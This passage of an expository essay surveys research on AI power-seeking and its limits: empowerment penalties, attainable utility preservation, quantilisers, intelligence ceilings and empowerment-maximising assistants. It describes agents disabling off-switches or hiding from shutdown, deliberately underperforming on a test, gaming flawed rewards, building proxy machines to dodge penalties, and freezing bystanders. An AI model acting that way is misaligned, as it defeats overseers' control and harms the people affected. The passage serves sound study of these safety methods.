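Hayashi and Takahashi's convergence result comes from Catt and colleagues, who reported that Self-AIXI approaches AIXI and inherits its maximal universal intelligence. As Hayashi and Takahashi state it, the expected gap between Self-AIXI's value and the best possible value shrinks to zero, provided the agent's hypotheses include the true environment and its class of policies is broad enough. They add that the divergence between π* and ζ also shrinks to zero, but this second claim doesn't follow from equal value. On the faulty drinks machine, always pressing key 1 has the same value as always pressing key 5, yet each policy assigns zero probability to the key the other presses.

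Later work also qualifies the original result. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* constructs a computable environment and a reference machine with which Self-AIXI never converges to AIXI. *A Model-Free Universal AI* criticises the original proof's assumptions as ad hoc. Without them, it proves a weaker guarantee that Self-AIXI eventually comes within a small margin of optimal value. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) notes gaps in the theory and gives theorems for a version with a *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs even if those programs consult it.

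Even a perfect proof that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI would show only that Self-AIXI seeks influence where AIXI does. Hayashi and Takahashi imagine an agent choosing between a region with many possible actions and one with few, with the same immediate reward in both. An agent with a bonus for empowerment would choose the first region because it offers more control. AIXI would choose it only if it expected the extra control to bring more reward later. This is the ordinary argument that agents seek influence as a means to their goals.

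### A goal that is best served by giving up options

Suppose the person at the vault wants it to stay shut for a hundred nights. They can't stand guard, and each night there is a 1% chance that a passer-by opens it. If they leave the door as it is, the chance that it stays shut throughout is 37%. If they weld it, it will certainly stay shut, but their empowerment over the vault falls from 1 bit to 0.

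Their ability to achieve a range of goals falls too. Before welding, they could open the vault at some point with certainty, or keep it shut with a probability of 37%, an average of 68% over the two goals. After welding, the probabilities are 0 and 100%, an average of 50%. Welding is still the right choice for what this person wants, and a policy would score higher by welding the door in any environment that rewarded keeping the vault shut. An agent with high universal intelligence is better at telling when influence is worth having, so it may acquire influence or give it up.

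There is therefore most reason to expect an agent to seek influence when its goals are unknown, its environment offers large and lasting gains in control, and it would give up little to acquire that control. Turner and colleagues' theorems explain why such gains would serve many possible goals. The theorems don't give the probability that a particular trained agent will pursue these gains, because that depends on which goals its training tends to produce.

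## Limiting an agent by penalising or capping a measure

Developers who can't predict which goals training will give an agent could try to limit it in a way that doesn't depend on its goals. They could subtract a measure of its influence from its reward, so that it gains influence only when the extra task reward exceeds the penalty, or they could cap how hard it searches for better results. Either limit helps only if a lower score on the measure means less danger, even when the agent is trying to lower the score.

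### A penalty on empowerment

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, discuss a robot that cleans offices. Its designers can penalise it for knocking over a vase, but they can't list everything else it might damage. They would also prefer it not to carry a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics, even if it has no plan to use the water there. One idea is to penalise empowerment, so that the robot maximises

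task reward − λE

where E is its empowerment and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The bucket gives the robot new options, such as soaking a computer, so carrying it into the room would cost reward.

Amodei and colleagues acknowledge that the idea wouldn't quite work as written, because empowerment measures how precisely an agent controls its environment and not how much it changes. They give the example of a button that cuts the electricity to a million houses. The formula shows why this counts as only one bit:

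E = max I(A;S) = max [H(A) − H(A|S)]

An agent that can only press the button or leave it alone has two possible actions, so H(A) is at most 1 bit. All the houses go dark together, so their number doesn't affect the calculation. A robot that could switch twenty desk lamps independently would have 20 bits, and under the penalty it would count as twenty times as influential as the robot at the button.

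The opposite error occurs if someone writes down everything the agent does. The notes are part of the future state, so the actions can be read from that state and H(A|S) is 0. Empowerment is then as high as the number of action sequences allows, even if the agent is locked in a single cell. A penalty on empowerment would also give the agent a reason to avoid the note-taker or a security camera, which its owners would not want.

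A penalty on empowerment can reward destruction. If a robot can leave a vase whole or break it, the vase adds 1 bit to the robot's empowerment, and breaking it removes that bit. If the penalty is λ per bit at every step of a 100-step task, breaking the vase at the first step reduces the total penalty by about 99λ.

Reversing the penalty doesn't solve the problem. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) observes that an agent that maximised empowerment would avoid irreversible damage but would also interfere with events around it. Penalising only *reductions* in empowerment would miss some side effects. For example, an action that permanently closes off eight possible results and opens up eight others leaves empowerment unchanged. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) mentions a variant that minimises only the irreversible or "destructive" part of empowerment and had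 shown promising results on toy problems.

Amodei and colleagues still thought the example encouraging, because it shows that a simple formula can capture a very general notion of influence.

### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

The best-developed repair is *attainable utility preservation* (AUP). *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) assumes that designers will often specify the wrong reward and correct it later. The correction is useless if the agent has already broken the equipment it needs. The agent should therefore preserve its ability to pursue the correct goal, even though it doesn't know what that goal is.

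Turner and colleagues considered empowerment too sensitive to how someone encodes the actions. If "go to the next room" is one action, for instance, a robot can cross a building in five steps, but if its actions are small movements of its wheels, it can barely leave the spot. AUP instead uses a list of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could expect if it took action a in state s and then did its best for goal i. The penalty compares this with doing nothing for one step, written ∅:

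PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The agent then maximises

R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s), where SCALE(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Dividing by the scale keeps the units of the auxiliary rewards from affecting the penalty. AUP and POWER both use attainable reward, but AUP adds up the size of every change, whereas POWER averages over goals, so a gain for one goal can offset a loss for another.

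The vase example shows how this penalty differs from an empowerment penalty. Suppose one auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 per step while the vase is whole, and the other gives the same reward while it is broken. With Turner and colleagues' default discount factor of 0.996, a reward of 1 per step for ever is worth 250. If the robot does nothing for a step, the two goals are worth about 250 and 248. If it breaks the vase, they are worth 1 and 249. The penalty is the total change, about 250, and the scale is about 498, so with λ = 0.67 breaking the vase reduces the robot's reward by 0.34. A robot that gets a reward of 1 for its task would therefore walk around the vase unless the detour reduced that reward by more than 0.34.

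Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five *gridworlds*, small simulated rooms made of squares. In four of them, the agent had to avoid getting a crate stuck in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its own off-switch, or blocking a pallet on its way to someone. In the fifth, it earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and was not supposed to put the vase back afterwards. They also changed parts of the design to see which mattered.

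| Version | Tests failed |
|---|---|
| Full AUP, with a perfect model of the room | None |
| No penalty | Crate, person, off-switch |
| Compares with the starting state | Off-switch, pallet |
| Compares with never having acted | Vase |
| Penalises only losses of ability | Off-switch |
| Has no model and compares one step at a time | Off-switch |
| Relative reachability, an earlier method | Off-switch, vase |

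These failures depend on what the agent compares the world with. An agent that compares the world with its starting state treats every change as damage, so it stops the pallet. Amodei and colleagues had warned that such an agent would resist natural changes and other people's actions. An agent that compares the world with one where it never acted is penalised for as long as the vase is whole, because the vase would have smashed without its help. It therefore collects its reward for the rescue and then puts the vase back on the belt.

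Turner and colleagues penalise gains in ability as well as losses because an agent that is about to be shut down has almost no ability to pursue anything, and avoiding shutdown increases that ability. If the penalty counted only losses, the agent would not be penalised for hiding from the people who wanted to switch it off.

The version without a model fails the off-switch test because the effect of its choice is delayed. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, and the agent has two steps in which to disable the switch. Disabling it now is worth 250. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because this value is calculated as if the agent will disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is therefore only 1, although disabling the switch determines whether the agent runs for ever or shuts down. Full AUP avoids this by simulating several steps of inaction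 after each choice, which requires a model of what will happen.

### From gridworlds to SafeLife

Small rooms with one possible accident each are a weak test, so Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, used SafeLife, a video game with billions of states. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules make cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earned rewards for building or removing certain patterns. The researchers measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed green cells, which nobody had told it to leave alone.

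The experiments used a single auxiliary goal. A neural network, trained on scenes from the agent's random exploration, compressed each scene into one number, which served as the auxiliary reward. The table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | Higher | 28% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |
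| Build patterns among more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns while yellow cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |

Surprisingly, one arbitrary goal was enough. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying a pattern makes many goals harder to achieve at once, so almost any of them can be used to detect the damage. But they had expected more auxiliary goals to work even better, as in the gridworlds, and were surprised by the results with four and eight goals.

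The results also have limited generality. In the main comparison, the agents played the levels they had trained on, and side effects tended to increase when training covered more levels. Agents given a crude penalty for every changed cell caused fewer side effects than AUP agents in two of the tasks, though they also earned less reward. Where yellow cells appeared at random, agents with the crude penalty usually earned no reward because they wandered erratically. Since AUP only shapes what the agent learns, the agent can still do serious damage during training.

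### Where attainable utility preservation fails

A strong enough penalty stops the agent from doing its task. In the gridworlds, reaching the goal ended the episode and set every auxiliary value to zero. The penalty then equalled the scale, so the reward for finishing was 1 − λ, and no agent with λ above 1 ever finished. In SafeLife, the agent stopped moving at high values of λ. *RLVP* (2026), a study of training with penalties, calls a similar result the "inaction trap". When its agents learned from a penalty alone, their success at the task fell to zero in every run.

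A penalty that is too weak permits damage, and AUP gives designers no principled way to choose the right strength. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adjust the penalty weight λ during use. They raise it after each harmful outcome and lower it after safe ones, and prove that the long-run rate of harm approaches a chosen target. This method suits frequent small mistakes better than a disaster that can happen only once.

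Doing nothing isn't always a safe baseline either. Amodei and colleagues mention a robot carrying a heavy box, and a car is a clearer example. If the driver lets go of the wheel, the car crashes, so every correction that keeps it on the road would count as a large impact. Designers can still choose the baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps AUP's step-by-step comparison with inaction, while *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures harm against a reference action that designers specify or take from an existing policy.

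The button that cuts power to a million houses remains a problem. Suppose the agent can restore the power by pressing the button again, and that the two auxiliary goals reward lit houses and dark ones. Pressing the button delays one goal by a step and brings the other forward by a step, so each value changes by about 1. The total change of 2 is divided by a scale of 498 and multiplied by λ = 0.67, which gives a penalty of 0.003. That is less than a hundredth of the penalty for breaking the vase. Leaving the power off afterwards adds no penalty, because the agent is doing nothing. Simulating more steps of inaction doesn't help, because the agent could still restore the power at the end of them. AUP penalises an agent for what it makes impossible for itself, so the penalty doesn't reflect that the people in the houses can't restore the power.

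For the same reason, the penalty doesn't cover what other machines do unless their actions affect the agent's own options. In principle, an agent could build a second machine that pursued the main goal and kept the agent's auxiliary values exactly where inaction would have left them.

### Quantilisers and the 1/q bound

Instead of penalising influence, a designer can limit how hard the agent optimises. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains when full optimisation is safe. If a specified score differs from the intended one by at most ε for *every* available policy, the policy with the highest specified score falls short of the best by at most 2ε on the intended score, because the specified score can be up to ε too high for the chosen policy and up to ε too low for the best one. But an error that is small in every tested case may be much larger for the unusual policies that a strong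 search finds.

In 2015 Jessica Taylor proposed an agent that needs a weaker assumption, the *quantiliser*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where she worked, describes it as a compromise between a human and a maximiser. It chooses an action as follows:

1. Start from a trusted distribution of actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one.
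2. Rank the actions by expected utility.
3. Keep the best actions, down to the point where they make up a fraction q of the trusted distribution.
4. Pick one of these at random, in the proportions that the trusted distribution gives them.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out the definition and the proof of its main property. Let T(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution and P(a) its probability under the quantiliser. The kept actions have a total probability of q, so scaling them up to a total of 1 means dividing each by q. An action at the cut-off may get less than this, and every discarded action gets zero. Therefore

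P(a) ≤ T(a)/q for every action a

Now let c(a) be the cost of each action, which can be anything as long as it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up gives

Σ P(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ T(a)c(a)

The quantiliser's expected cost is thus at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. This bound holds even if nobody knows what the costs are or which actions cause them.

With q = 0.01, the bound is a factor of 100. Suppose people doing a certain job cause a disaster of cost 1 once in 10,000 tries, an expected cost of 0.0001. If the utility function wrongly ranks disastrous actions above all others, they all fall within the top 1%, and the quantiliser causes a disaster with probability 0.0001/0.01 = 0.01, which is the worst case. A maximiser with the same utility function would cause a disaster every time.

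The cap can also be expressed as optimisation power, with the trusted distribution as the baseline. When there are many actions and no ties, an action drawn from the trusted distribution scores 1.44 bits on average, and the quantiliser's action scores log₂(100) = 6.64 bits more. Each further bit doubles the maximum expected cost.

The quantiliser limits each action separately, which is a much stronger restriction than a cap of 6.64 bits on the *average* divergence from the trusted distribution. Suppose a disaster has a trusted probability of one in a billion. Under the average cap, an agent could cause it 20% of the time and behave normally otherwise, because its average divergence would be only 5.3 bits. A 0.01-quantiliser could cause it with a probability of at most one in ten million.

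The trusted distribution also addresses an older problem with *satisficers*, agents that accept any result above a threshold. A satisficer might build a maximiser, since that is an effective way to exceed the threshold. According to MIRI, a quantiliser would avoid this if building a maximiser were very unlikely under the trusted distribution.

### When the trusted distribution isn't safe

The bound is relative to the distribution it starts from, so it is only as good as that distribution. If people cause the same disaster once in 50 tries, the bound for q = 0.01 is an expected cost of 2. This bound rules out nothing, because the disaster has a cost of 1 and its expected cost can't exceed that.

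Carey points out that the guarantee also requires a known limit on the size of any benefit the specified reward leaves out, though the reward may leave out harms. Suppose that half the demonstrations do 100 units of good, the other half do 100 units of harm, and the reward omits both. The omissions cancel out on average, so imitating the demonstrators is harmless on average. But a quantiliser with q = 0.5 might keep only the harmful half. If the omitted benefits have no upper limit, plain imitation still has a guarantee but the quantiliser does not.

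Carey compared quantilisers with imitation and full optimisation in three simulated tasks. Full optimisation exploited the specified reward in all three, and the quantilisers did better by the true measure. In one task, the agent was supposed to hop forwards, but its reward measured how far it leaned, and the optimiser learned to lean over and fall. The quantiliser with q = 0.01 hopped substantially better than the imitator, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitators in the other two tasks. One of these was a pinball game, the only task where the theory gave a guarantee. This result is consistent with the guarantee, which limits losses but doesn't ensure an improvement on imitation.

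A language model trained on human behaviour could supply the trusted distribution. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that this gains little, because a quantiliser is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful. Quantilising also takes a lot of computation, since finding an action in the best 1% takes about a hundred samples for every choice, and each additional bit of optimisation doubles that number. *Quantilization*, a reference entry last edited in 2024, calls the quantiliser more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

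### Repeated choices

The factor of 100 applies to a single choice. Suppose a harm requires ten particular actions in a row, each with a trusted probability of 1%. People following the trusted distribution would complete the sequence once in 10²⁰ attempts. But if the utility function ranks the required action first each time, a 0.01-quantiliser is certain to cause the harm, because that action alone makes up the best 1% at every step. The ten choices add 66 bits, and the bound grows from 100 to 100¹⁰.

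The agent could instead choose a whole ten-step plan at once from the best 1% of plans. The factor of 100 would then cover the entire sequence, but the 6.64 bits would be spread over all ten steps. That average of two-thirds of a bit per step leaves little room to improve on what people already do.

*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to agents that make many decisions in a changing environment. It replaces the unknown cost with an unknown penalty in the reward. It also generalises an earlier result, which assumed independent costs in a repeated game. That assumption excludes the ten-step example, where no single action does any harm.

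*Limited optimisation* remains a broader research aim. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) groups quantilisers with satisficers and *myopic* training, which ignores results beyond a short horizon. All three rest on the intuition that exploiting a flawed reward takes more optimisation than doing what the designers wanted. Myopic training, with overseers approving each step, has stopped some language-model agents from exploiting rewards through multi-step plans. But naive myopic training might produce agents that can't plan for the long term.

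### A ceiling on universal intelligence

Universal intelligence scores a whole policy, so developers couldn't easily subtract it from the reward for each action. They could only set a ceiling, such as 0.5, and refuse to run any policy that scored higher.

Such a ceiling would hardly restrict what an agent could do in our world. If the shortest description of this world took 1,000 bits, its weight in the score would be 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹, and an agent that went from useless to perfect here could raise its score by no more than that. A program that was very good at breaking into real computer networks but bad at everything else would stay well below the ceiling, while a general learner that spent its time on crossword puzzles might exceed it.

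The ceiling would also let through capable agents that minimise reward or ignore it, since both score low. It would not depend on the stakes either. A policy has the same score whether its owner connects it to a drinks machine or to the electricity grid, because the connection changes only the environment.

It would also be impossible to check that a policy was below the ceiling by calculating its score, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. Finding a shorter program for an environment increases that environment's weight in the score, so an estimate safely below the ceiling could later turn out to be too low. The score would also depend on the reference machine, so a developer who could choose the machine could get almost any agent approved.

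A test on sampled environments, such as Legg and Veness's, avoids the uncomputable part and could identify systems that learn unusually well. A high score might be a good reason to examine a system more closely. But an agent that recognised the test could score low on purpose, and even a low score that wasn't deliberate would not rule out any of the exceptions above.

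## Assistants that maximise human empowerment

Under attainable utility preservation, a robot that cuts the power to a million houses gets a tiny penalty, because the robot can restore the power even though the residents can't. One response is to measure the residents' influence instead of the robot's. The robot then chooses its behaviour π to preserve or raise

E_human = max I(A_human; S_human), given π

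The channel runs from a person's actions to what that person later senses, and the assistant's behaviour is part of it. In the lamp room, an assistant that repairs a switch with a 10% misfire rate raises the person's empowerment from 0.53 bits to 1 bit, while one that holds the switch in place lowers it to 0. Turning the lamp on for someone who wants light does not raise their empowerment.

### Three heuristics in place of three laws

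Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics forbid a robot to harm a human or allow harm through inaction, and require it to obey orders and protect itself, with the earlier laws taking priority. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, argue that a robot can't apply such rules, because even lawyers disagree about what counts as harm. They propose three channel capacities that a robot could try to keep high.

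| Heuristic | Channel | What it guards against | Closest law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human empowerment | From the person's actions to the person's sensors | The robot obstructing or injuring the person, or leaving them in danger | First |
| Transfer empowerment | From the person's actions to the robot's sensors | The robot drifting out of reach or reacting unpredictably | Second |
| Robot empowerment | From the robot's actions to the robot's sensors | The robot breaking down or getting stuck | Third |

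Salge and Polani don't claim that these heuristics amount to a complete ethics. They treat them as secondary to whatever job the robot has.

In one simulation, a laser blocks a person's way but doesn't harm the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, because the person can then walk past. It is low when the robot stands right beside the person and gets in the way. If the person is too far from the laser to cross it soon, blocking the beam doesn't increase their empowerment, so the robot has no reason to do it.

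In another simulation, the robot shuts down automatically whenever it comes too close to a person. Its own empowerment is then zero, so robot empowerment alone would make it keep its distance. But transfer empowerment gives it a reason to stay near the person, who can influence what the robot senses by stepping towards it and disabling it. By the same reasoning, a robot that removed the shutdown mechanism would gain robot empowerment and lose transfer empowerment. Its choice would depend on how its designers weighted the two.

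Guckelsberger and colleagues used a weighted sum of this kind for a computer-controlled companion in a dungeon game. When two enemies threatened both the companion and the player, the companion first escaped death, then rescued the player and finally defended itself. This order made sense because the player had more health. But a weighted sum doesn't give the human strict priority, as Asimov's laws do, because a large enough gain for the companion can outweigh a loss for the player.

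In one version of the game, the companion also tended to avoid the player because its model treated all the player's possible actions, including shooting the companion, as equally likely. The researchers reduced this avoidance by adding an assumption that the player meant well.

A real robot would have to recognise people and model what they can do and perceive. It would also need a suitable horizon. Salge and Polani expect human empowerment to work best for immediate dangers, such as a bullet or a pit. Environmental laws restrict what people can do now to prevent damage much later, and a robot with a short horizon would count the restriction but not the later damage.

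### Helping someone whose goal is unknown

Franzmeyer and colleagues (2022) built an assistant that helps a "leader" without any information about the leader's reward. It maximises the number of states the leader can reach, which is equivalent to maximising empowerment if the result of every action is certain. The AI blogger Jacob Cannell describes their tests in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022). In a simple gridworld, the assistant opened a door for the leader. If it planned far enough ahead, it also stepped aside to let the leader walk down a tunnel to a large reward. With a shorter planning horizon, it blocked the tunnel, because the leader would have few options inside it.

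In a game of tag, the assistants had to protect the leader from adversaries. Those that maximised the leader's choices did even better than those trained by direct supervision, presumably because they got more frequent feedback.

Reachability isn't quite the same as influence. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) points out that a state can stay reachable purely because of other agents or outside forces. For example, a lamp on a timer still turns on and off when a person's switch for it is broken, but the person has no control over either state.

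An earlier method, from Du and colleagues' *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment* (2020), simulates random actions and uses the diversity of the final states as a proxy for empowerment. This works if the world is deterministic. On the faulty drinks machine, however, random presses lead to eight different drinks even though the person's empowerment is 0. The proxy fails here because it reflects H(S) but doesn't subtract H(S|A), the variation that comes from the machine.

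Du and colleagues also trained a copilot for the video game Lunar Lander, in which a pilot has to land a spacecraft safely. The copilot learned from a mixture of the game's reward and the pilot's empowerment. With suitable weights, it helped pilots land, usually by steadying the craft. When the weight on empowerment was too high, it overrode the pilot and hovered instead of landing, because a craft in the air can reach more places than one on the ground.

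Myers and colleagues' *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) uses *effective empowerment*, which is the mutual information between a person's actions and later states under the person's actual habits. It is easier to estimate because it doesn't require finding a maximum over possible habits. A neural network can learn it by contrasting states that followed an action with states that didn't.

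A drawback of the change is that effective empowerment is zero both for someone who always turns a perfectly reliable switch on and for someone whose switch is broken. The measure therefore doesn't distinguish settled habits from helplessness, and an assistant could raise it by making a person less predictable.

### Coding assistants that stop at a decision

Developers often train language models with preference models, which learn to predict the replies people will prefer. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) tested preference models on 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote several replies to each prompt, and a preference model selected the best. It sometimes chose a potentially disempowering reply even when one without that problem was available. The prompts weren't typical of real conversations, but the result suggests that training for immediate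 satisfaction may not be enough to protect users' control. *Who's in Charge?* recommends preference models that include empowerment in the training signal.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, did train language models on a form of empowerment. They wanted a coding assistant that would write the obvious parts of a program and stop when the programmer had a real decision to make. Their method, Empower, needs only finished programs, with no ratings from users:

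1. Cut a program at a random point.
2. Have a language model estimate the probability of the text that follows, one token at a time.
3. Find the longest continuation whose total probability is above 2^(−η), where η sets how cautious the assistant is.
4. Train the assistant to write that continuation and then stop.

With η = 0.32, for example, the threshold is 0.80. If the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.50, the running products are 0.98, 0.93, 0.84 and 0.42, so the assistant learns to write the first three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

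The link to empowerment is an inequality. The mutual information between someone's next token and the later text can't exceed the entropy of that token:

I(next token; later text) ≤ H(next token)

If the next token is nearly certain, choosing it gives the programmer almost no influence, so they lose almost nothing when the assistant writes it. But an unpredictable token doesn't necessarily give them much influence. It may be an important design decision or just an arbitrary variable name, and Empower stops at both because it doesn't estimate how much a token affects the program.

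Ellis and colleagues used attempted solutions by the language model Gemma-3-27B to 4,138 programming-competition questions as training data. The same model then simulated the human programmer on 554 test problems. Empower raised this simulated programmer's success rate by an average of 192% over a baseline trained without the stopping rule. It also beat the baselines when Llama-3.3-70B simulated the programmer.

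The researchers then ran a double-blind study with 18 people. Each participant worked on a problem alone for 25 minutes, then spent 15 minutes with each of two assistants, Empower and an untrained version of the same model limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. For this study the researchers set η to 4, which lowers the probability threshold to about 6%.

| | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
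| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | About 208 | About 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

These figures imply that people accepted roughly 17 suggestions from Empower and 21 from the untrained model, yet they preferred Empower, which did less. This is good evidence that programmers like an assistant that stops when it is unsure what comes next, but not that participants solved more problems with it. A designer could also have reached the same rule without the idea of empowerment.

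Predictable text can also matter to the person writing it. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests of how well AI assistants support human agency, includes conversations in which a student asks for guidance but not the answer. The model scores well if it helps the student think the problem through. A beginner may need to write a routine loop many times to learn it, but Empower would write it for them. The beginner wouldn't lose any influence within an hour, but might over a career.

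### Empowerment as a substitute for human values

Cannell proposes human empowerment as a target for AI systems far more capable than people. Power helps with nearly every final goal in the long run, so he concludes that a safe AI wouldn't need a detailed model of human values. It could give people power and let them decide how to use it. He adds that any very capable AI will need to model itself and others, so an altruistic AI could be built much like a selfish one, except that it would maximise other people's empowerment.

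In the comments, he puts the claim in mathematical form. Let V(w) be how much a person values a state of the world w, P(w) the person's power in it, and β the factor that discounts each step of delay. Then, as β approaches 1,

best plan for Σ βᵗP(wₜ) ≈ best plan for Σ βᵗV(wₜ)

If someone cares about the distant future almost as much as the present, the plan that gives them the most power also best serves their values.

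This goes well beyond Turner and colleagues' theorems about keeping options open. Power is useful for most goals because the agent eventually uses it to achieve them. An agent that keeps three final states within reach for ever never receives the reward for being in any of them.

Charlie Steiner makes a similar objection in a comment on the essay. He argues that an AI designed to keep him powerful would oppose his using that power, since he might use it up. It would rather persuade or rewrite him to want power for its own sake. A human, a sadist and a paperclip-maximising machine would all end up wanting the same thing. Cannell replies that a superhuman AI could create wealth for people more effectively than it could turn them into better earners, and that it would have to preserve their identity for their empowerment to mean anything. He accepts that empowerment always favours the long term,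 and suggests using learned human values for the short term.

That is a large concession, because somebody now has to decide where the short term ends. Another commenter points out that a short cutoff makes the AI short-sighted, while a long one means it never lets people spend their money. The same commenter lists ways people deliberately give up options, such as taking a submarine trip or letting fellow protesters tie them to a tree. Cannell answers that many of these convert one kind of power into another, since a submarine trip makes a good story to tell friends. He says the copilot hovers because the game is short, and that it would land if the craft had limited fuel and the pilot had years to live after landing. He is probably right about Lunar Lander, but this doesn't help when what someone wants really does leave them with fewer options.

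The hardest case in the thread is someone who, after 500 good years, decides to die. Cannell accepts that their death would never serve the goal of an AI that maximises only their empowerment. He sees this as an advantage of his proposal, because he expects any fully aligned AI to prevent suicide by removing the suffering behind it. Another commenter replies that several countries allow euthanasia and that it can be the right choice. In this case the proposal loses its main attraction, which was that it left people to decide how to use their power.

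Cannell also argues that the values furthest from empowerment are the ones most likely to change anyway, so building them into an AI could be disastrous. A commenter responds that these values determine whether the future is worth having, so it matters a great deal how they change.

Another objection is that the formula can overstate how much control a person has. Suppose an AI puts a person in front of a box that encrypts whatever they do and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. Every action has a different enormous effect, so the person's empowerment is huge, but they can't bring about anything they want. In a related example from Cannell's essay, some short string of characters, typed today, would give you control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, so a naive calculation counts the money as already yours. He proposes counting only the results a person could feasibly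 work out how to produce. This would also lower the score of the encrypting box, but the AI would then need a good model of what people know and can compute, so maximising empowerment would lose some of its simplicity.

Even if human empowerment were the right target, it would be hard to check that an AI had adopted it. Cannell acknowledges that selfish and altruistic systems would both begin by gathering resources and knowledge, and might act and talk alike for a long time. He hopes researchers could tell them apart by using simulated test worlds and tools for inspecting a system's internal workings.

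### One person's gain and a bystander's loss

Cannell wants to empower humanity broadly, but most assistants work for one person at a time. Yang and colleagues give the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager. The manager gains flexibility and everyone else on the team loses it. To measure such losses, they compare a trained assistant with a reference assistant in the same setting:

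disempowerment = bystander's empowerment with the reference assistant − bystander's empowerment with the trained assistant

Both terms are discounted totals of effective empowerment over an episode. The reference assistant acts at random.

The experiment used five-by-five grids with random walls and boxes. A user and a bystander each walked to a goal, earned a reward and got a new goal elsewhere. Neither could walk through a box, but the assistant could move boxes. One version of the assistant learned to maximise the user's empowerment over three steps, and another learned to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment, out of 100 layouts per row.

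| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

In one layout from the third row, the bystander starts in a corner behind a box. The user's goal never appears in that corner, so the assistant that infers goals gains little by moving the box and learns to leave it there. Confined to one cell, the bystander has 0 bits of empowerment. With the box gone and no other obstacles, it could reach ten cells in three steps, giving it up to 3.3 bits. The assistant that maximises empowerment does less harm here, because the corner is part of the space that the user might want to control.

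In other layouts, the assistant interfered more actively. An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. In the last row, assistants that inferred the user's goal froze the bystander whenever it tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as noise. Assistants that maximised the user's empowerment gained less from freezing the bystander, because they calculated empowerment on the assumption that the bystander moved at random.

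A theorem also gives a condition under which the bystander must lose overall. Suppose that, compared with the reference, the trained assistant makes ten more moves that help the user and each reduce the bystander's empowerment by at least half a bit. If all its other moves give the bystander at most 3 bits in total, the bystander loses at least 2 bits overall. The theorem only adds up gains and losses and doesn't predict how often an assistant will make such moves, so the experiments matter more.

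The percentages depend on the baseline, which is an assistant that moves boxes at random. That assistant will sometimes free a trapped bystander by accident, so the trained assistant in the corner example counts as disempowering even though it leaves the bystander where it was. The rates might be lower if the baseline were no assistant. They also include small losses along with large ones.

One possible repair is to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 106 layouts where serving only the user had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and didn't change significantly in the rest, but the user earned significantly less reward. With many bystanders, the assistant would have to know what actions are open to each of them. Somebody would also have to choose how much weight to give each person's empowerment.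 Equal weighting assumes that a bit of empowerment is worth the same to everyone, whatever it lets them control.

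## When more influence does not help people reach their goals

One bit of empowerment can come from a choice that someone cares about or from one that nobody cares about. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) propose that an assistant should instead protect people's ability to attain goals. The assistant considers a wide range of goals people might have and assesses how well they could attain each one, without trying to find out which goals they actually have.

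### Attainment capability and individual power

Heitzig and Potham treat a goal as a set of states of the world in which the person would have what they want. *Attainment capability*, C(s, g), is the probability, discounted for delay, that a person in state s would reach goal g if they pursued it. It is 1 if the goal already holds and 0 if the interaction has ended without it. In every other state,

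C(s, g) = γ × E[C(next state, g)]

where γ is slightly below 1. The expectation uses a model of how the person would behave if g were their goal. This model can include mistakes, habits, social norms and wrong beliefs, whereas POWER assumes the best policy for every goal.

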